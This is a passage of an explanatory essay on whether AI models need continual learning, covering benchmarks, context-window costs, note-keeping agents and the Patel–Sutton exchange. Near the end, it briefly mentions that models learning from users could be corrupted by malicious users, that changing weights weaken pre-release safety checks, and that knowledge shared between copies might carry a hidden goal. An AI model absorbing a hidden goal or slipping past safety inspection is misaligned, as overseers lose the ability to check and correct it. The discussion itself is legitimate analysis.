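A test of office work supports his view. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) retests agents on 690 tasks that involve a calendar, an inbox, customer records and similar databases. In 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of them. By 2026 the completion rate had roughly doubled on a corrected version of the test. Models got much better at this kind of work without learning on the job. The tasks don't build on one another, so an agent has little to gain from remembering earlier ones.

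An employee's tasks are connected, however, so success at separate tasks doesn't settle Patel's question. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 tasks, each consisting of five assignments in the same professional role, with later assignments drawing on earlier ones. In one task, an engineer first compares two versions of a chip design and eventually writes up its faults for customers. The agents can keep notes and saved procedures, but their weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

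These headline scores don't distinguish poor learning from ordinary mistakes, so although they seem to strongly support Patel, Greenblatt could cite them just as easily. To pass an assignment, an agent must meet every requirement on a list that averages 27 items. If it fails an assignment, it can't attempt the rest, which also count as failures. An agent that learned nothing and had a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all assignments and finish 24% of tasks, almost exactly matching the best system. The assignments are meant to get harder, though, so an agent with a steady pass rate might still be learning.

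The benchmark also measured the effect of feedback. After a failure, some agents were told which broad category of requirement they had missed and given one more try. This raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though a second try would probably have helped a little even without the hint.

### Mowshowitz's reply: use the existing tools

Mowshowitz called Patel's story about the rewritten paragraph "totally a Skill Issue", meaning that the fault lay with the user. He argued that if a few paragraphs in Patel's style were enough to improve the model's suggestions, Patel could collect good examples and start every session with them. Patel could also train LoRAs on his preferences and occasionally fine-tune the whole model. For the optimisation that Claude Code kept undoing, Mowshowitz suggested explaining the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for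 each other, though he didn't know whether this would work yet. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet turned it into an easy product.

An experiment published that October tested both remedies on writing style. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and trained writers to produce passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, readers with postgraduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations. The odds ratio for faithfulness to the author's style was 0.16, where 1 means no preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT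 on an author's complete works, the odds ratio rose to 8.16, and the expert readers chose the AI's passage about 74% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found the same reversal among expert readers.

So putting examples in the context window, the simplest of Mowshowitz's suggestions, did badly with the readers most like Patel's editors. General readers saw no significant difference in style even before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. At the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues give, this implies about three million tokens of each author's writing, some 20,000 times the length of a 150-token paragraph. Within the range they tested, having more of an author's text did not produce better imitations, so a smaller collection might be enough.

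Patel may have such a collection for transcripts, if he kept the automatic versions alongside the ones his editors finished. Editing transcripts looks like a good candidate for fine-tuning, and Greenblatt and Mowshowitz are probably right about that task. But a model fine-tuned in October on past episodes doesn't learn from a correction in November unless somebody trains it again. Fine-tuning gives Patel a better starting point without addressing his complaint that models don't improve on the job.

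Mowshowitz also answered this by saying that people forget how much time and money it takes to train a person. Many employees aren't profitable for years, and an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and a residency. A company that put comparable effort into an AI for one job, with its own tools and training data, might get much more than five out of ten. He thought few companies bothered because models were improving so fast that the work might soon be obsolete. This explanation is reasonable, but his approach makes the employer responsible for noticing what the AI should learn, and Patel valued his editors for noticing that themselves.

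Users were still doing most of this work in November 2026. *Decision Context* (2026) describes a security analyst who tells an agent to check access policies before network settings and explains that a certain service returns its results one page at a time. The agent improves during the session, but afterwards "every correction must be repeated". Most corrections never reach the system prompt, and many apply only in certain situations, so a fixed list of rules handles them badly. The paper proposes a test of 71 scenarios in which the agent receives corrections on one subject and must then apply them to another.

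## August 2025: The reply that longer context and saved notes will be enough

Mowshowitz and Greenblatt had told Patel how to get more from the tools he already had. In August 2025 Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, went further and argued that developers don't need to copy human learning at all. He expected that a model given enough of a user's history to read would soon be indistinguishable from one that learns as people do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had made a similar case two weeks earlier.

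### Lambert calls it a systems problem

Lambert published the reply, "Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning", in his newsletter *Interconnects* on 15 August. He mainly objects that Patel wants language models to be more like people. In his analogy, birds inspired the first aircraft, but the AI industry now has its Wright brothers' plane and should turn it into a 737 as fast as it can. He compares the dispute to the one over reasoning, where models turned out to be able to reason, though not the way people do, and he expects the same of learning.

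The comparison is fair but limited, because Patel's test was about results. He asked whether an AI video editor would be as good as a human one after six months, regardless of how it reached that level. Lambert's argument therefore also depends on context delivering those results, and he predicts that it will.

He called continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought people gave models almost no information to work with, and he knew of nobody who had collected everything relevant to their job in a form that a model could easily read. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything published in his newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the million-token windows that Claude and Gemini then offered, though he admitted he had never tried it. He thought an agent with access to every post, tagged by topic and by how well it did, could easily give him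 useful advice. He expected better tools for managing such context in 2026, and in-context learning that "feels like rapid adaptation" in 2027.

Lambert conceded that without memory features, the language models of the time were "hopeless at solving continual learning". He didn't expect more context to produce superintelligence either, because work such as novel biological research takes skills that no archive contains and that a model would have to learn through reinforcement learning. His standard for AGI was also lower than Patel's, since he considered the chatbots of 2025 a form of AGI already. He was wary of the alternative, an AI that learns directly from its users' reactions, because he thought that making users the training environment led to dystopia.

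### What Amodei said in 2025 and 2026

Amodei's best-known remark on the subject comes from an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). When Kantrowitz read out Patel's complaint, Amodei answered that there was "maybe some evidence" that this was another problem that is "not as difficult as it seems", and that it "will fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things". The interview came out on 30 July, though Transformer dates the remark to August and omits the "maybe". Amodei didn't describe the evidence, but he cited reasoning as a precedent. He said it had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning and letting the model write things down overcame it.

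In the same answer, he said that AI could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved the problem, because ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could never read a new textbook would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He also said that models do learn within the context window, and that nothing in machine learning prevents a window of 100 million words, which he took to be roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said this would fill many of the gaps but not all. For the rest, he mentioned methods that update the weights, with an inner loop that learns within one episode and an outer loop that learns across episodes.

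By February 2026 Amodei was less sure that continual learning needed solving. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He thought that this, together with what models learn before release, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning AI that matches Nobel laureates intellectually and can do the digital work people do. He said he didn't know for sure. He also saw "a good chance" that within a year or two Anthropic would work out how to make a single model learn on the job, and he named longer context as one of several ideas for doing so.

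Patel returned to his podcast, saying that models now did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of finding clips. In June 2025 he had given them a five for his production tasks in general. He still couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company, and that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. Patel thought programming was a special case, because the codebase serves as an external memory and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view, because if a model can get everything a new employee learns in six months by reading the codebase, then having that information in context replaces six months of learning on the job.

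Both of them could be right, since the answer depends on how much of a job somebody has written down. Amodei expected an AI video editor to work out the unwritten parts itself by watching Patel's old interviews, reading what viewers said about them, going through the edit history, and asking Patel and his staff questions. He gave roughly even odds of such an editor within one to two years, or perhaps one to three, which is at least three years sooner than Patel's 2032.

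### How notes stand in for learning

The LessWrong post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes the usual substitute in its plainest form:

1. An agent works on a task, with everything it reads and does in its context window.
2. When it finishes, it writes a few short notes that every later session should see, such as that the company prefers German. The scaffolding pastes these into each new window.
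3. It also writes long documentation of what it did and found out, and saves it to disk.
4. The next session starts with the short notes and searches the documentation when it needs a detail.

When the context window fills up in the middle of a task, the summary an agent writes works the same way. In both cases, the agent writes for a successor that will have no other information about the work.

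This is hard to do well because the model has to separate what it learned in this session from what any fresh copy would already have, then predict how a fresh copy will interpret the note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved many irrelevant facts. Models can also overuse a note. The post shows Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, bringing up a stored note about apples in conversations where it didn't belong.

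The post suggests training for this skill directly. A model finishes a task and writes notes, which fresh copies then use on further tasks. The reward is how well the model and its copies did, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. Most of the further tasks would resemble the first, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The post offers this only as a sketch. The training would happen before release and would teach the model to keep good notes in general, while anything specific to a user's job would be kept in the notes.

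Short notes take a while to fill a context window. In the post's example, an agent with a million-token window reserves half of it for the current task. It does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, so the other half lasts 50 days. At 100 tokens per task, it would last 500 days. By then the company would have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and compress them. The post concedes that the agent becomes more intelligent only when this new model arrives.

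### What three years of context would cost

The other approach is to keep everything. Suppose a person's reading, listening and thinking come to about 40,000 tokens a day. That makes 1.2 million tokens in a 30-day month and about 44 million in three years, or 44 times the size of a one-million-token context window. Counting only 250 working days a year brings the three-year figure down to 30 million. Amodei's 100 million words would be about 133 million tokens, at roughly four tokens to three words.

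Meta has published the design of Llama 3 70B, so anyone can work out what such a window would take. For every token it reads, the model computes numbers called keys and values in each of its 80 layers. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier text and the values to draw on it. The computer stores both in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each layer has eight sets of keys and values with 128 numbers apiece, and each number takes two bytes:

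80 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The model also has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. With n tokens in the window, this takes about 2.6 million × n arithmetic operations per new token. Passing a token through the model's 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion operations, however long the text is. Beyond roughly 53,000 tokens, attention takes more operations than the weights do, and the number keeps growing as the text gets longer.

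| What the window holds | Tokens | KV cache | Attention work per new token, as a multiple of the work done with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 million | 0.39 TB | 22 |
| Three years | 44 million | 14.4 TB | 820 |
| 100 million words | 133 million | 44 TB | 2,500 |

A cache covering one month would fit next to the model's weights on a single eight-chip server from early 2025. A three-year cache would be too large for Nvidia's GB200 rack, which has 72 chips and about 14 terabytes of fast memory. It would fit in the 20 terabytes of that rack's successor, but the successor would have to read the whole cache for every token it wrote, which would limit it to about 40 tokens a second at best. These figures are for one user. A company normally spreads the cost of its chips by serving many people at once from the same weights, but each person would need a separate cache.

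Newer designs need less storage. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed cache of about 70 kilobytes per token, so three years' worth would take 3.1 terabytes. Amodei told Patel that long context "isn't a research problem", and these figures support that claim as far as storage is concerned. But it is an expensive engineering problem, and progress had been slow. Patel pointed out in the same interview that windows had grown from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly that range for about two years. Users also reported that models got worse when their windows were very full. Amodei said this may be because companies train a model on shorter texts than they later let it read.

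The figure of 40,000 tokens a day also reflects a human's pace. The agent in *Prosaic Continual Learning* uses 500,000 tokens per task and completes ten tasks a day. At that rate it would produce 44 million tokens in nine days. An agent working at machine speed has to summarise or discard most of its experience even on very generous hardware, so the quality of its notes still matters.

### Do models learn from what is in the window?

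Storing a text helps only if the model can apply it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CL-bench* with 500 documents written by experts, each containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training. Some set out the laws and precedents of an invented country, and others gave the rules of a new game, the manual for an unfamiliar product or the data from an experiment. Ten leading models had to use the documents to solve 1,899 tasks, such as deciding a case under the invented laws.

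The models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7%. A model solved under 1% without the documents, so the models did learn something from them. They did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks where they had to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulated environment. These tasks are perhaps the closest to learning a job by watching it done.

Longer context windows wouldn't have helped, because the documents averaged only 10,400 tokens and the longest had 65,000. Dou and colleagues found that a large share of the failures came from models ignoring information in the document. But the marking was strict, with an average of almost 17 criteria per task. If a model must meet every criterion to solve a task, and the criteria are independent, a model with a 92% chance of meeting each one will solve about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 is also several generations old, and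 newer models probably score higher.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods of managing context on the same benchmark, and they gave only limited gains over putting the full document in the window. The paper also traced some 17,500 requirements for the answers to their sources. More than 95% came from the task or the document, and most of those were stated there explicitly, so the models had the information they needed but didn't use it.

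A job also involves learning from one's own attempts, and no document can supply those lessons in advance. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and strategy games. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with deliberately obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 searches per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering how the database works can raise its score. Halfway through, the names and formats of the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

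A strong model might do well on all this without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory of earlier questions and once without, and measure

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent saves 20% of its searches without memory and 40% with memory, it has gained 20 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 25%.

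The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its context window, came out almost exactly there, with a gain of 25.4%. The same model with a notepad that it rewrote as it went gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate method that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system. Agents often kept a wrong early assumption about their surroundings even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. They also relied too heavily on the most recent questions.

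These results favour Amodei's version of the reply over the one that relies on notes. Keeping everything worked better than summarising it, but becomes impractical as experience accumulates. The gains are hard to judge because the formula compares an agent with a theoretical maximum, and a person would also need some searches to learn the database.

Notes have done better in other tests. The Berkeley comparison *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* included chains of actions in a web application, where each step changes what the agent faces next. ACE's playbook and fine-tuning both beat the untrained model at every chain length, although success still fell as the chains grew. When the tasks were unrelated, however, ACE's accuracy on the financial questions fell after the switch to biology, much as GEPA's had. A larger model than Qwen3-8B might write better playbooks.

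Notes are also easy to transfer between models. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) have fixed weights and store lessons from the feedback they get during ordinary work. These lessons remained useful when the researchers transferred them between two different models, in either direction. Patel had hoped that copies of an AI would one day pool their experience by merging their weights, and shared notes already let models pool experience in a modest way.

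In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* still described continual learning as a key challenge for agents with fixed weights. That benchmark doesn't separate learning from general ability, so it can't show whether notes have closed the gap that Asawa and colleagues measured in June.

### Patel in August 2026: no sequence of notes is enough

Patel had not changed his mind a year after Lambert's reply. His August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that AIs can't do whole jobs as competently as people if they have to "write Markdown files from session to session". He uses the example of a line of saxophone students who leave notes for one another to conclude that "at some point, you have to accumulate the experience into the brain", and he expects this to be true of many skills AIs will need at work.

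Unlike most beginners, however, a language model has practised nearly every kind of writing and programming before it reads its first note. The notes may only need to show which of the many things it can do is wanted. Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He accepted that memory and small added sets of weights don't allow radical changes, but thought they could handle the kind of preferences Patel was describing.

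The writing-style experiment of October 2025 suggests that even this overstates what notes can do, since expert readers disliked the imitations until the researchers had fine-tuned the model. Asawa and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. An agent with a full record of its predecessors' attempts did better than one with notes, but this shows only that the notes left out something that text could have conveyed. The saxophone argument depends on lessons that no text can convey, and a benchmark of database searches is unlikely to contain many.

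Most of the essay is about what would change if models learned in their weights. A company that keeps its notes in files can easily take them to another supplier. If the AI itself had been learning for months, switching would be like replacing an experienced employee with one who had to be trained from scratch, so the supplier could charge more. AI companies would feel pressure to release their best models sooner, since models used only internally couldn't learn from customers. Safety checks before release would be less informative if the weights changed every day, so Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. He knows of little research on how to keep such a model from picking up bad habits or being corrupted by a malicious user.

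Personal weights would be expensive too. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 texts at once with the same weights. A large company could generate that many with its own version, but one person with a private version might pay over a hundred times as much per token. Notes avoid this cost because everyone still shares the same weights. Very long contexts avoid only part of it because each user still needs a separate cache.

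### Byrnes: imitation does not produce a learner

Steven Byrnes, who also criticized Silver and Sutton's reward scheme, raises a more fundamental objection in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, arguing that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating someone who has it.

A program that learns a game by adjusting its weights after every move will play very differently after a million moves. A second network, trained to imitate the first and then fixed, could keep up with these changes only by, in effect, running the first program's whole learning process inside its own temporary calculations. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. A language model that imitates people's writing has the same problem, because people's brains change as they learn. It can copy what they wrote before and after learning something, but this doesn't enable it to reproduce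 the learning in between.

The obvious answer is that a language model has a context window and can write notes to itself there. In reply, Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

His reason is that the number of layers in a model limits how many steps of understanding can build on one another. To produce one token, a model passes the text through its layers once, from first to last. A layer can use what lower layers have computed about earlier words, but not what higher layers have. Linear algebra requires many successive steps, since nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. If each new idea took 15 layers to grasp (an invented figure),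 Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, could build at most five ideas on one another. It then starts the next token from the first layer with the same weights, so the textbook is no easier to understand. When a human student spends weeks on the same books, her brain keeps changing as she studies.

One commenter objected that a model can get past the limit by writing, because each token that comes out of the top layer goes back in at the bottom. A model that has worked out the first five ideas could write a simple explanation of them, then start from that explanation on a later pass and reach the sixth. The stored keys and values would then do much the same job as updated weights. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is only one more page of textbook, and that good textbooks already contain it. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to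 its own lower layers, and to try another when one failed. He agreed that current models were bad at this and that training them to do it could be very inefficient.

They disagree about whether a sentence can easily give a model a new idea or only bring up one it already has. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when they wrote. The closest evidence is probably *CL-bench*, which includes invented programming languages and mathematical systems. Models had a success rate of 17% with the documents and under 1% without them, so they can use some rules they have never seen. But the invented material still relies on familiar concepts, such as courts in an invented country, and none of it requires learning as many new ideas that build on one another as linear algebra does.

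Patel's video editor doesn't require one either, because a preference for clips that open with a bold claim uses only ideas that models learned in pretraining. The commenter made a similar point about AI research, where he thought plenty of progress could come from the statistics and machine learning that models already know. If Byrnes's argument is right, it is a bigger problem for Amodei's country of geniuses, whose members would eventually have to work with ideas that aren't in any training data.

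## September 2025: Sutton's claim that language models predict what people say, not what happens

Those who replied to Patel in August assumed a language model as the starting point and argued about what to put in its context window. Richard Sutton thought a language model was the wrong place to start. In an interview that Patel released on 26 September 2025, Sutton said that reinforcement learning is about understanding the world, while language models "are about mimicking people". Patel kept asking why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton gave several answers, some more convincing than others.

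### Sutton's objections

Sutton's main objection is that language models model people who talk about the world, not the world itself. He grants that they have "the ability to predict what a person would say", but not that they can predict what will happen. A language model can tell a user that a glass pushed off a table will break, because people write that, but it has never pushed a glass off a table and seen the result.

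Sutton also said that language models have no goal. He likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that next-token prediction was the model's goal. Sutton disagreed because a prediction doesn't influence which token comes next. A chess player's move changes the board, but the next word of a training text stays the same whatever the model guesses.

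Patel hoped that imitation would give a model a prior, a reasonable initial belief that experience could then improve. Sutton replied that prior knowledge requires ground truth, some fact that shows whether the belief was right. In reinforcement learning, the right move is the one that leads to reward, so a learner can check a teacher's advice. Sutton said that nothing defines the right thing to say in a conversation.

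Sutton's last objection was that unexpected events don't change a language model. Patel answered that a model halfway through a mathematics problem often writes that its approach is wrong and starts again. That is true, but it happens in the context window and doesn't change the weights. During pretraining, however, a model does learn from unexpected text. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The same text doesn't change the weights after release, so Sutton is right about released models but wrong about pretraining.

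### The agent he wants instead

Sutton would start from the agent proposed in the April essay, which learns from one long stream of experience. Everything it knows is a prediction about this stream, so it can test what it knows by waiting to see what happens. The agent has four parts. A state representation summarizes its current situation from what it has sensed, a policy chooses an action, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow. The fourth part is a transition model, which the essay calls a world model.

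In Patel's video editor, the state representation might record that Patel has rejected two clips today. The policy proposes a third clip, which opens slowly. The value function estimates how pleased he will be with the month's work, and the transition model predicts that he will object to the opening. If he likes it, the agent corrects the transition model at once, even if it receives no reward.

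Patel doubted that rewards carry enough information to teach a whole job. Sutton agreed that the reward is small, but said that the transition model learns from everything the agent senses. He added that the model can cover more than physics, such as Patel's knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton for the interview.

Patel also asked how an agent could learn from a reward that comes once in ten years, such as the sale of a startup. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent, which he explained with chess. The value function gives each position a number, V, which here is the estimated chance of winning. After each move and the opponent's reply, the program moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

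V(old position) ← V(old position) + α × [V(new position) − V(old position)]

The number α sets the size of the adjustment. If the game is over, the new value is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Suppose a program plays three games, and in each it passes through positions A, B and C and then wins. In position A, neither side is ahead. In position B, the opponent has left a knight undefended, and in position C, the program has taken it. All three values start at 0.5, and α is 0.5.

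| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After game 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| After game 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| After game 3 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.9375 |

In the first game the program learns only from the result. In the second, taking the knight raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.75 in the middle of the game, which immediately makes the capture more likely in future. By the third game, credit has reached the earlier move that led to position B. The program now gets feedback on individual moves, although the only reward is for winning. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned to play this way in the 1990s.

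A founder can't run thousands of startups, though, so the value function would have to estimate progress in unfamiliar situations. Sutton admitted that the field has no good methods for this kind of generalisation. People get many of their first estimates of progress from one another. A founder who has never sold a company knows that signing a large customer is progress because other founders have said so. Patel wanted language models to provide roughly this kind of head start.

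### The big world hypothesis

Sutton agreed with Patel that employees become useful by learning on the job. He argued that the world is so large that nobody can teach an agent in advance everything it will need. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* describes an early talk on this "big world hypothesis" by Khurram Javed, later Sutton's partner at Oak Lab. The hypothesis holds that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to behave in all of it. The world also includes other agents, and two equally complex minds can't each contain a full model of the other.

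An agent that can't store everything about its world does better if it keeps adjusting to the part it is in. Imagine an editing agent that can store only one preferred clip length. Half its clients want 30 seconds and half want 90. If its makers fix the length at 60, it is off by 30 seconds for everybody. An agent that adjusts the length to its current client will soon be right, with no extra storage. Language models have billions of weights, but they also have vastly more to fit.

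*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) expresses the hypothesis mathematically. Earlier versions limited the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues instead make the agent part of its environment, so it is always smaller than its world, however large it grows. It resembles a program run by a pattern of cells inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. They score the agent on "interactivity", which is high when its behaviour keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from its past. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their tests, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear networks scored higher as they grew.

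The score rewards an agent for continuing to find new things to learn, so the result doesn't show that a bookkeeper's job requires continual learning. It also doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights, because the formal agent's internal state changes with each input and could include a file of notes. The big world hypothesis is a good argument for learning after release, but Lambert and Amodei could accept it and still rely on context.

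Sutton assumed that what an agent learns goes into its weights. Like Patel, he expected copies of an agent to share what they learned in different parts of the world, but he warned that knowledge from another copy might contain a virus or a hidden goal, and that you could "lose your mind" by absorbing it.

### Do language models follow the bitter lesson?

Many people who build large language models cite Sutton's own work in their defence. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually win by a large margin. He wrote that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later holds them back. Chess programs built on human understanding lost to massive search, and the same happened later in Go. Speech recognition and computer vision moved to statistical methods and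 then to neural networks. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could scale without limit.

Language models use enormous amounts of computing power, but Sutton told Patel that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If they do, language models will be another case of the failure he had described. In his summary of the argument a week later, Patel added that most of the computing power that goes into a language model is wasted, because it is spent running the model after release, when the model learns nothing.

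The 2019 essay fits this reading less well than Sutton suggests. In its examples, the researchers who lost had written knowledge into programs by hand, such as rules about chess or descriptions of the human vocal tract. The neural networks that won in speech recognition learned from huge training sets, largely recordings and transcripts made by people. By that standard, learning from human data is one of the winning methods, at least until the data runs out. Go supports Sutton better because AlphaZero learned without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from them.

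When Patel asked why developers couldn't begin with a language model and add experience, Sutton conceded that there is no reason why starting from human knowledge "has to be bad". But he said it had always turned out badly in practice, and guessed that researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach. This prediction about researchers' habits is weaker than his claim in the same interview that a language model can't hold prior knowledge at all. By 2026 he had dropped the stronger claim. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that there was "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that it and learning should be friends. Javed didn't object to any amount of pretraining, as long as the model kept learning afterwards.

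### Patel's case for imitation first

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that models lacked continual learning, learned inefficiently and depended on a limited supply of human data. But he still expected language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors of the kind Sutton favoured. He borrowed Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but no civilisation could have gone from water wheels to solar panels without them.

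His practical argument is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If the correct answer is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, a network with random weights would produce it about once in 10⁵¹ attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward. A pretrained model that succeeds three times in 100 would receive enough rewards to learn from. Patel pointed to the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written whole applications, and said that nobody knew how to train a model to do this from scratch. Sutton hoped for a different head start, in which one agent learns from experience and its makers copy it, but the first such agent would still have to learn without a head start.

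Patel also argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are the same kind of thing, because imitation is reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses a token and is rewarded for guessing well. The mathematics partly supports this. If a model samples a token from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 for matching the text, its expected reward is p, the probability it gave to the right token. Reinforcement learning therefore raises p, while pretraining raises log p. For any one token, both change the weights in the same direction, but the pretraining update is 1/p times as large. At p = 0.01 it is a hundred times as large, because reinforcement learning samples the right token only once in a hundred guesses on average, while pretraining uses it every time.

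This doesn't answer Sutton's objection about goals, since each episode ends before the guess can have consequences. Patel accepted that the reward measures only what a person was likely to write. He thought it mattered more whether a "model of humans" helps a system learn from real results later, and the mathematics medals suggest it does.

### Whether children imitate

Patel and Sutton spent much of the interview disagreeing about how children learn. Patel thought it obvious that they begin by copying the adults around them. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. He argued that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that psychologists recognize no basic animal learning process called imitation. He also said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human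 intelligence.

Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely take many steps, which nobody could work out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called such learning "a small thing on top" of trial and error. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on LessWrong, explains the exchange by saying that Patel's model of intelligence was science and engineering, while Sutton's was the human infant.

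Sutton gave a better explanation in 2026, when he told Sequoia Capital that a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but can't tell the pupil how to move the muscles that pronounce it. Javed added that the same movements in another person's mouth would produce a different sound. This is a good argument about bodies and would apply to a robot. But a language model outputs text, so the teacher's word "Paris" is an example of exactly what the model should produce. Infants may have no such examples for their muscles, but that doesn't show that examples are a poor way to begin learning to write or program.

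### Can a language model predict what happens?

In his main objection, Sutton treats human text as a record of what people say, but some of it also records what happened. A terminal log, for example, contains each command followed by the computer's response, and a network that predicts the log has to predict both. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes more generally that next-token prediction can teach a model either to choose actions or to predict their results, depending on how the sequence is arranged. Experiments are needed to determine how much language models learn about results in this way.

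In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in five text-based simulated environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and software tools that answer requests (StableToolBench). The model read the actions and responses so far, followed by a new action, then predicted the environment's reply and whether the task had succeeded. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real outcome exactly.

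They tested existing models with no examples and with three. They also trained two small open models on records of what each environment had done: 40,000 attempts for each of the first three, 70,000 for WebShop and 160,000 samples for StableToolBench. These are the percentages of correct predictions for the strongest existing model overall and for one of the small ones:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
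|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

Claude could therefore predict more than half of what happened in three of the environments without any examples, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that language models can't predict events at all. The scores are a rough measure, though. Exact matching penalises a correct answer that is worded differently. The three examples also show a model the expected format as well as the rules, so GPT-5's rise from 13% to 49% on SciWorld when given them may partly reflect learning the format. Claude's scores could also be too high, because several of these environments had been public for years and transcripts of them may have been in its pretraining data.

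The trained model did far better. It learned from records of actions and their consequences, the kind of data Sutton recommends, but it started as a pretrained language model, as Patel proposed.

Small errors could still add up over a long task. To check this, Li and colleagues had seven AI agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained model, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these repeated actions by the agents' normal success rate. The average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, so plans made inside the model mostly worked in the real environment. In WebShop it was only 0.67, because the model couldn't predict what the shop's search would return. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

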